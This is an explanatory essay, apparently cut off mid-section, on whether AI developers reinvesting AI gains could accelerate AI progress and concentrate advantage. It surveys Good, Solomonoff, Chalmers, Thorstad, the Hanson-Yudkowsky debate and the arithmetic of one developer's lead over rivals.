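# Feedback Loops in Which AI Developers Reinvest Early Gains from AI in Faster AI Progress

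## How the feedback loop is supposed to work

AI developers are companies that train their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies now use their models to help build the next ones. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

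Some researchers think this practice could change both the speed of AI progress and the distribution of its benefits. Their argument descends from I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines could design better machines, but it also involves money and competition. Put in order, it makes six claims:

1. AI developers have the strongest models before anyone else does.
2. Those models help most with software and research, which is the work developers do.
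3. Developers keep part of the resulting gain.
4. They reinvest what they keep in research and computing power.
5. AI progress speeds up.
6. The developers in front move further ahead of everyone else.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. To train it, the developer runs the network over huge quantities of text and other data, then over practice tasks, and corrects the numbers a little each time. One training run can take three months or more. The computing power (compute, for short) used to train a model is called training compute.

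Before committing to a run of that size, researchers test ideas, such as a different network design or mix of data, on smaller runs. These tests use a lot of experimental compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Once a model is finished, it uses inference compute to produce every answer, whether for a paying customer or for one of the developer's own researchers.

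Developers can improve a model just by using more compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3, which was essentially a larger GPT-2 yet could write working code and translate between languages. Developers can also improve the software, which here covers network designs, training methods and the selection of data. Algorithmic efficiency measures much of the progress in software. It rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability, so if a level that took 100 units of compute last year takes 50 today, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

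A developer can use such a saving to train a model of the same quality with less compute, or use the same compute as before to train a stronger one. The second option makes the feedback loop conceivable without new hardware, because a discovery about training leads directly to a more capable system.

### What each claim needs, and what would break it

Developers get a head start by using new models before they release them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI company staff, academics, officials and forecasters, found that developers often use new models for their own research during this period. The advantage lasts as long as the gap between internal use and release. It would disappear if developers released each model as soon as it worked, or if rivals had an equally good one by then.

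Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give four reasons why AI should help developers more than it helps, say, law firms. AI research is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it would bring a large competitive edge, and developers have unmatched data on their own workflows. Toner and colleagues describe a "dual advantage": developers' staff know their models well enough to give them suitable tasks, and they naturally tune new models for the research tasks they know best. One employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

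The usual measure of such help is uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output or speed of a person or team. Uplift on one task can be much larger than uplift on the whole job. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 22 hours, an uplift of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, the uplift would be only 2. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it is probably the most serious threat to the claim about research work. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, although several developers report that AI generates most of their new code. If choosing what to investigate remains slow human work, it will limit how much AI can speed up research as a whole.

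The developer must then capture the gain from AI, which means keeping it, either by using the AI in its own work or by earning income from it. Competition can prevent this. If several developers sell similar models, prices fall and customers get most of the benefit, and rivals get it if research findings leak.

Reinvestment means spending captured gains, or money that investors supply in expectation of later gains, on further AI research and compute. Outside investment has funded more of developers' budgets than revenue has, so the loop can start well before the income arrives. It can also stop while the models are still improving, if investors lose patience or if developers cannot buy what they planned to with the money. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

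More research effort does not guarantee faster progress. Chan and colleagues name four frictions. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute and training needs data, and either may run short. Some tasks may resist automation. And some processes, especially long training runs, take time no matter how many researchers there are. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that models can produce good training data for themselves in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. They can do this less often in biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment.

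Finally, a lead grows only if followers fail to keep up. They may run the same loop themselves. A smaller company can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which saves much of the compute. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have done this illicitly.

### Two ways to keep a gain, two loops

In the research feedback loop, a developer uses its model in its own AI research, which produces better models that can do more of that research. In the economic feedback loop, the developer sells access to the model or uses it to attract funding, then spends the money on compute, data and staff to build better models.

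The research loop can run quickly because a developer can use an improved model for further research almost at once. Its strength depends on a question posed in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*: if research effort on algorithms doubles while the number of chips stays the same, do the algorithms become at least twice as good? If they do, the developer can run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips, and their work can produce the next doubling. If they don't, each round yields less than the one before, and the loop fades.

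The economic loop is slower because chip factories and data centres take years to build, but 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for it stronger. With twice the compute, a developer can run twice as many copies of a model and also train a better one, so its income can more than double. This loop stops when an additional chip earns less than it costs. AI could also speed up chipmaking, and Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops alongside software.

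The two loops support each other in the long run because income pays for the experimental compute that research needs. In the short run they compete for inference compute, and a developer that is short of it has to choose between serving customers and running research agents.

### How strong a loop is

Economists measure the strength of each step in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If a bakery with ten bakers and one oven hires an eleventh baker, which is 10% more labour, and produces 4% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is about 0.4. The elasticity falls as the bakery hires more people, because once the oven is always full, another baker adds almost nothing. Experimental compute may limit AI research in the same way, so that extra researchers add little once all the compute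 is in use.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a whole loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. In an invented example, if 1% more algorithmic efficiency gave 0.8% more capability, and 1% more capability gave 0.5% more new discoveries, the loop would return 0.4% for every 1% put in. Whether a loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and on any other loops operating at the same time.

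Loops of different strength lead to quite different outcomes. The table shows an invented index of AI capability over four years. Without help from AI, the index doubles every year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| One-time boost | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Higher but steady growth | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 |

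A one-time boost might come from a coding tool that every researcher adopts in the second year. The index jumps, then goes back to doubling, but stays 50% higher than it would otherwise have been. With higher but steady growth, the index triples every year. A loop too weak to sustain itself can produce this by amplifying the growth in staff and compute that developers are paying for anyway. In the last row, the yearly multiple rises from two to three to four to five. This counts as self-sustaining acceleration only if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or compute.

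The one-time boost and the acceleration have identical figures up to the second year, so an observer at that point could not tell them apart. Real data are also far noisier. Toner and colleagues found the same difficulty among their experts. Both those who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could explain why any contrary evidence would soon be followed by the trend they predicted.

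The sources agree more about the present. Naam, arguing the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also judge the loop too weak to sustain itself, though they find it is strengthening. Chan and colleagues, who are much more worried, say that productivity gains have not reached the required level but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The dispute is mostly about how much stronger the loop still has to become, and whether anything will prevent that.

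The term "recursive self-improvement" can mislead because sources define it differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for any contribution of AI to making better AI, even one that only multiplies the speed of progress or soon fades. AISI reserves it for a process that needs no human intervention.

### Acceleration and concentration

The table does not show which developer benefits. If two developers both follow the accelerating row, progress becomes very fast, but neither gains on the other. Now suppose that the leading developer's index keeps doubling every year, while its rival loses customers, cannot afford enough compute and slows to one doubling every two years. After four years the leader is at 16 and the rival is at 4. The lead has grown even though progress at the frontier has not accelerated.

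The two can still affect each other, and part of the connection depends on whether one measures a lead in months or in capability. Ord notes that faster progress widens the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, that rival has 25%. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power.

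A leader's lead, measured in months, can also shrink while progress is fast. On tests of cyber skills, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is evidence that followers are catching up, at least in cyber skills, but it doesn't alone show whether the gap in capability has narrowed. If a follower moves from eight months behind to six while the time it takes frontier capability to double falls from eight months to three, the follower goes from half of the leader's capability to a quarter.

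### Which evidence tests which claim

Developers publish no systematic figures on how much of their research AI does, or on how much of a new model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. So outsiders have to test each step of the loop separately, using evidence that varies widely in quality.

| Evidence | Claim it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates and rules on access to the strongest models | Developers have the strongest models first | Depends on what developers disclose about unreleased models |
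| Experiments, field studies and benchmarks | Models help most with software and research | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Developers' own records of AI use | Models help with research, and developers capture the gain by using them internally | Voluntary and patchy |
| Company finances | Developers capture income and reinvest it | Budgets reflect investors' hopes as well as earnings |
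| Historical data on research effort, compute and algorithmic efficiency | More research effort makes progress speed up | Past research by people may be a poor guide to research by AI |
| Capability gaps between developers over time | The lead grows | Gaps in months and in capability can move in opposite directions |
| Surveys, interviews and forecasts | Mainly that progress will speed up | Respondents work from the same incomplete data |

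## The argument that machines could build better machines

The idea behind the research loop is much older than the evidence for it. The British statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once people could set a machine to work designing a better one. He gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

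1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine will therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines will design better ones in turn, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Good expected the first such machine by 2000 and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was wrong about the date, but today's frontier models are neural networks.

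Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. Suppose an ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, which designs one that is 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, as Good says, but the endless series adds only about 21% in total. To get an explosion, Good needs the unstated premise that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. The design work can get harder, as long as the machines' ability to do it grows at least as fast.

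### Solomonoff's equations

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the argument into mathematical form. He started from hardware. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, thanks to a community of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. Solomonoff asked what would happen once people could buy machines that did the same work. His model has two equations:

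- dc/dt = R × x
- d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the original human community counted as 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and it also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy new machines. In the second, the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the price halves every four years, the familiar rate, when c is 1 and every two years when c is 2.

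Combining the equations gives dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. The squared term makes the growth explosive. Once c is large, a community twice the size grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The community reaches infinite size after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes this take less than five times as long.

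To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so hardware for 10,000 artificial researchers would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1 and put the infinite point about 11 years later. These dates account only for hardware. Solomonoff thought the necessary general theory of problem solving might take 1 to 50 years to find.

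Eliezer Yudkowsky published a simpler version in 1996 that is easy to check by hand. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months, and the total time approaches four years as the doublings continue. The table adds three invented cases in which each doubling needs more work than the last.

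| Years needed for | Same work each time | 1.5 times the work | Twice the work | Three times the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second doubling | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Third doubling | 0.5 | 1.13 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fourth doubling | 0.25 | 0.84 | 2 | 6.75 |
| All further doublings complete after | 4 years | 8 years | Never | Never |

This makes Good's missing premise exact. Progress accelerates if each doubling of speed takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows if it takes more than twice as much. If it takes exactly twice as much, speed keeps doubling every two years.

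Both versions make the strong assumptions that AI researchers are as good as human ones, benefit from each hardware improvement at once, and need only labour and computers to make the next one. Chips have to be made in factories, and Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. Solomonoff did not believe that growth would reach infinity. He noted that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid, and that past gains had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies not yet discovered. He still thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely.

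### Vinge and Kurzweil

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea the "singularity" in 1983 and made it widely known with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that the human era would end once machines surpassed human intelligence, and that people could not foresee what would follow. He could be right about the limits of prediction even if growth stayed well short of infinite. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He also thought the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If so, the first successful program would have plenty of computing power, and the early steps of an intelligence explosion could be quick.

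The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected extremely fast growth but no mathematical singularity, meaning no date at which growth becomes infinite. In Kurzweil's 2001 model, knowledge and computing power raise each other in direct proportion, which by itself produces exponential growth. Spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate keeps rising. The result is a double exponential, which has a finite value on every date.

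Yudkowsky's series would have no end point if its doublings took 2 years, then 1 year, then two-thirds of a year, then half a year, with each time equal to 2 years divided by the number of the doubling. The total time would then grow without limit as more doublings were added. This would hardly matter to anyone living through the first decade, because the first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take just under six years.

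### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to say which step they rejected. He has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

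Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and he allows centuries for the first premise. All three premises hold only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

The second premise depends on how people first make human-level AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software isn't clearly extendible, because a more faithful copy is still only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

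The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument needed this premise but left it unstated. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, as in Chalmers's 21% example above, no number of generations will reach that level.

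Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only one self-improving ability, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that people care about. This makes the argument easier to apply to AI developers, whose models are especially good at software. But the link may not hold, because programs that write better programs need not become better at medicine or diplomacy. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" gains on AI research tasks from "broad" gains in economically valuable work.

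Chalmers grants three groups of obstacles:

- **Structural obstacles.** Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of these.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The ability that improves itself may have little connection with the abilities that matter.
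- **Manifestation obstacles.** A disaster or a shortage of resources may intervene, or people or machines may choose not to build the next system.

He thinks deliberate choice is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, though he doubts that a ban could hold forever. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

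Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis only briefly. He argues that small differences in design ability can produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer, whereas an average person would have created nothing of importance. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers concedes that the success of his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and regrets that none of the commentators focused on it. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this. Because the argument has the same form as Good's, any reason to think machine design is different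 must come from facts about machine design.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) scrutinizes the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers had hoped someone would. Thorstad points out that the Turing example covers only a single moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The example also does not separate intelligence from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

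Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies made up for it with enormous increases in labour and capital. Thorstad argues that the problems themselves become harder, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty. Even a small decline in productivity in each cycle would add up to a very large one over many cycles.

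The best reply is that AI researchers can multiply faster than the problem gets harder. A reader makes this point in the comments under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post on Thorstad's paper, and Thorstad's chip figures illustrate it. With a doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last, far below the factor of two at which the series in the table stops accelerating. With Yudkowsky's starting point, the series would end after a little under five years instead of four. Whether diminishing returns refute the argument therefore depends on how steep they are.

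This reply does not answer Thorstad's second objection, which concerns bottlenecks. The chip industry's extra effort included capital as well as labour, and AI researchers cannot replace a factory by thinking faster. By Amdahl's law, making nine-tenths of a process instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. Thorstad lists mining, manufacturing plants and energy supply among the things that AI could not make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Defenders can answer that a tenfold acceleration would still be enormous, and that machines could work on the bottleneck too. Both answers are reasonable, but they support a weaker claim than Good's intelligence explosion.

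Thorstad also warns against extrapolating growth too far. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Rapid growth in AI could flatten in the same way, and physical limits on chips and energy make it certain to flatten eventually. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to them.

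Thorstad raises another objection, citing research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. However, the chess result depends on the scale used. Each fixed gain in rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. Chalmers had already conceded that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. The dispute is therefore hard to settle by measuring growth in intelligence, which is a good reason to measure research output instead.

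Thorstad argues against the prospect of growth by several orders of magnitude. He accepts that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, and that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His case against a singularity is therefore compatible with AI making AI research several times faster.

### What reasoning alone can settle

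Good's argument, once repaired, shows that if machines can do all of AI research, and if their ability grows faster than the work gets harder, progress will accelerate until something else runs short. No rule of logic or known law of physics prevents this from happening for a while. But the conclusion depends heavily on numbers that can't be derived from a definition of intelligence. In the series above, if each doubling takes 1.9 times as much work as the last, the doubling times keep shrinking and the series ends after 40 years, but if each takes 2.1 times as much, every doubling is slower than the one before.

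Researchers have to estimate that factor from the record of past research. They also have to find out how far extra AI labour can make up for scarce compute, how long each cycle takes, and whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. Good's premises also don't specify who owns the machines, so they don't establish whether any one developer would pull ahead.

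## The dispute over whether one developer could keep the gains

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one project could keep the gains from self-improving AI. Their long exchange of blog posts makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), whose title uses a slang word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Both thought machine intelligence could make growth far faster than it is today. Hanson expected the growth to spread across many firms, as it had after the invention of farming and industry, while Yudkowsky expected a single project to leave everyone else behind, possibly within weeks.

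### UberTool and Engelbart

In his opening post, "Fund UberTool?", Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that an imaginary company's plan had even a tiny chance of working. Companies use tools to make tools, and sometimes the tools form a cycle in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the cycle is short and each tool helps a lot, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. The company, UberTool, has found such a set. It plans to spend millions improving the tools, sell a few minor patents and keep the main improvements for its own tool developers. It will start competing in other industries only when its costs are low enough to dominate most of them. Such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

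The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including designing better computer tools. He then led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group could get far ahead of the world by improving its own tools, this group should have had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

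In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the rest of the world, but gave a different reason. Engelbart's software helped people type up their ideas but did little to help them think of new ones. If he overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. Even a large gain may not lead to another. A compiler, which translates and optimises programs, might make itself 50% faster when run on its own code, but the faster version is no better at finding further improvements.

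A company also depends on other people's progress. Engelbart's team would have had to buy its chips and electricity, and could not have improved either. Yudkowsky gave the example of a firm that makes 1% of the progress it uses. If it raises its research productivity by 50%, its overall progress rises by 0.5%. Such a firm may as well sell its tools, because keeping them secret gains it almost nothing.

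Yudkowsky expressed this with k, a symbol from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Here k is the ratio of each round of improvement to the one before. If k is 0.1, a 50% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 0.5% gain, and the rounds add up to about 56%. If k is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink.

The example of the 1% firm implies that k can differ between an industry and the companies in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1.2 for the AI industry. A developer that makes a quarter of the industry's progress and builds only on its own discoveries would have a k of 0.3. AI progress would accelerate across the industry, but a developer could run the loop alone only if it made more than five-sixths of the progress it uses.

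### Why growth might spread, and why it might not

Hanson's case that the gains would spread starts from ordinary competition. He listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best maker of a product, such as lawnmowers or mobile phones, is ahead of the others. The gap widens if past wins make future wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if information leaks, if firms share standards that make the leaked information usable, or if they buy parts from each other, since a winner's suppliers then gain too. The form of life that all living things share seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry left many winners. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the cases of farming and industry.

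Hanson thought that people who expect one group to take over imagine it as a self-sufficient tribe. In a modern economy, innovation in each field depends on advances in all the others. A group could break away only if it could keep making progress in its field without outside help, and if that progress was enough to dominate everything else. He expected AI developers to settle on common standards, as makers of earlier technologies had. Groups that share improvements would then usually beat loners who start from scratch. Developers who feared being left behind could also buy shares in one another.

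Yudkowsky replied that AI systems would find it hard to trade what they know. If two systems learn separately what an apple is, each stores the concept in its own form, so neither can readily use the other's. Improvements to an AI's code would be even harder to share, because a change written for one design may not work in another. An AI could therefore apply an improvement to itself far more easily than anyone could sell it to a rival.

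He also argued that AI could remove the dependence on outsiders that had held Engelbart back. The more of its research and supply chain a project keeps in-house, the more of each gain it can use to produce the next. He illustrated the danger with computer emulations of human brains running at 10,000 times human speed. A country that got an improvement 50 minutes before its rivals would have almost a year of research time to build on it. In the chip industry of 2008, by contrast, a promising laboratory result had no effect until somebody built a new factory.

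Near the end of the exchange, Hanson traced the disagreement to how AI improves. If it improves mostly by accumulating content, such as knowledge and many small features, the whole industry can grow quickly but one project would struggle to get far ahead. A runaway project would need a series of powerful insights into architecture, the system's basic design. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold. Hanson thought even this would fall well short of what Yudkowsky had in mind, and he saw no sign of such a series in AI research.

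Neither man foresaw today's technology well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. He favoured Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a database by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, reports that Cyc now claims 25 million entries. Frontier models learned far more from huge quantities of text. However, Hanson also said that AI would need a way to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which fairly describes training on the internet.

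Frontier developers use similar network designs, so a training method discovered at one company often works at another. Yudkowsky, who rejected neural networks as a basis for his own work, had expected AI projects to have incompatible designs. He was right that nobody can copy one model's knowledge directly into a model with a different design, but a rival can train on the stronger model's outputs instead. Hanson's prediction has so far been more accurate on the specific question of whether AI developers can learn from each other.

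### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long report included at the end of his book with Hanson. He called the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The owner of an AI system can use some of its intellectual work to improve the system, through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The return is the additional intellectual work that the improved system can do. If returns are high, each reinvestment makes a larger one possible, but if they are low, the process fades. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to draw their assumptions as curves of return against investment, so that they could use historical evidence to rule some of them out.

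Human evolution was one of Yudkowsky's main pieces of evidence. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and he saw no sign that producing it took a thousand times as much natural selection. Yet people can do science and chimpanzees cannot, so returns on better brains do not seem to have fallen steeply. This evidence is weaker than it looks because humans also have language and share knowledge across large groups, and someone who agrees with Hanson can attribute much of the human advantage to that sharing. Yudkowsky himself had warned in 2008 that a historical record usually fits more than one theory.

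High returns may also go to people other than the developer. A developer can reinvest only the part of a gain that it captures, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that scientists and research groups struggle to capture the value they create. He asked whether Einstein had died with even 0.1% of the value he created.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Faster progress widens the capability gap between a leading developer and a rival by an amount that depends on how much progress speeds up and how long the rival takes to follow. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's algorithms more efficient by a factor of the square root of 3, so the rival needs about 1.7 times as much compute to match the leader.

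Now suppose that the leader's AI becomes good enough to make progress ten times faster, and that the rival reaches the same point six months later. During those six months the leader makes five years' worth of progress, which multiplies its efficiency by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243. The rival then speeds up to the same pace, so the leader stays six months and a factor of 243 ahead.

The figure of 243 assumes that progress speeds up all at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation of AI research, the pace would take about a year and a half to rise tenfold, provided that returns to research stay at the estimates they cite and nothing else runs short. If the leader averaged five times the old pace over the last six months of that rise, its advantage would be about 16 by the end. A rival with twice as much compute could reduce the effective gap to about 8. That is still far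 more than 1.7, which is why Ord thinks AI improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The rival's delay matters more as progress gets faster:

| How far behind the rival is | Gap if efficiency triples every year | Gap if progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 243 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 16 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 week | 1.02 | 1.2 |

Several things shorten the delay. A published paper lets rivals use a method as soon as they can reproduce it. Researchers who change employer bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. Rivals can also copy a product's behaviour once it is on sale. If these channels instantly passed on half of the leader's progress, a rival that did no research of its own would need only about five weeks to reach the point where its own progress speeds up. By then the leader would be ahead by a factor of 3 instead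 of 243.

Leaks are rarely instant, though. People still need weeks or months to write a paper or change jobs, however fast the AI works. If progress is ten times faster than before and a discovery takes three months to reach a rival, the leader will have made another two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace by then.

AI may also close one of the channels, the departure of employees to start competitors. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI models, unlike human researchers, will presumably not be tempted to do this. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which is now a frontier developer. If AI does most of the research, departing employees may understand less of it and take less knowledge with them. But a thief who copied the model would get the leader's entire AI workforce,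 which is impossible with a human one. Trammell's main argument, that there may be limits to how many AI researchers can usefully work at the same time, is also a reason to doubt the tenfold figure.

### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when a project's lead would be large enough that its developers could stop worrying about rivals. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. A developer could keep its profits and its lead for decades and still fall far short of this.

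For Bostrom, whether one developer could keep the gains depends first on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the leading project's lead over the next one. In past races for important technologies, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it together. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible, and leaks would matter a great deal.

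The leading developer must also turn its AI's intelligence into power. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a group that had self-replicating machines a week before everyone else would still have to design weapons or a surveillance system before it could govern anyone, and that a week might not be enough. AI could shorten the design work, but somebody would still have to build and deploy the systems. Chan and colleagues think that very rapid AI progress could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that the spread of AI capabilities to other actors could preserve checks on power.

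Finally, the leader has to be willing and able to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. A company also has to contend with its own government. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the Hanson and Yudkowsky exchange, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. If the government took over the project, the country might keep the advantage even though the developer lost it.

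### Large developers instead of small teams

Hanson repeated his criticism in *The Age of Em* (2016). A passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) describes the typical story of a local explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture, and use it to race ahead.

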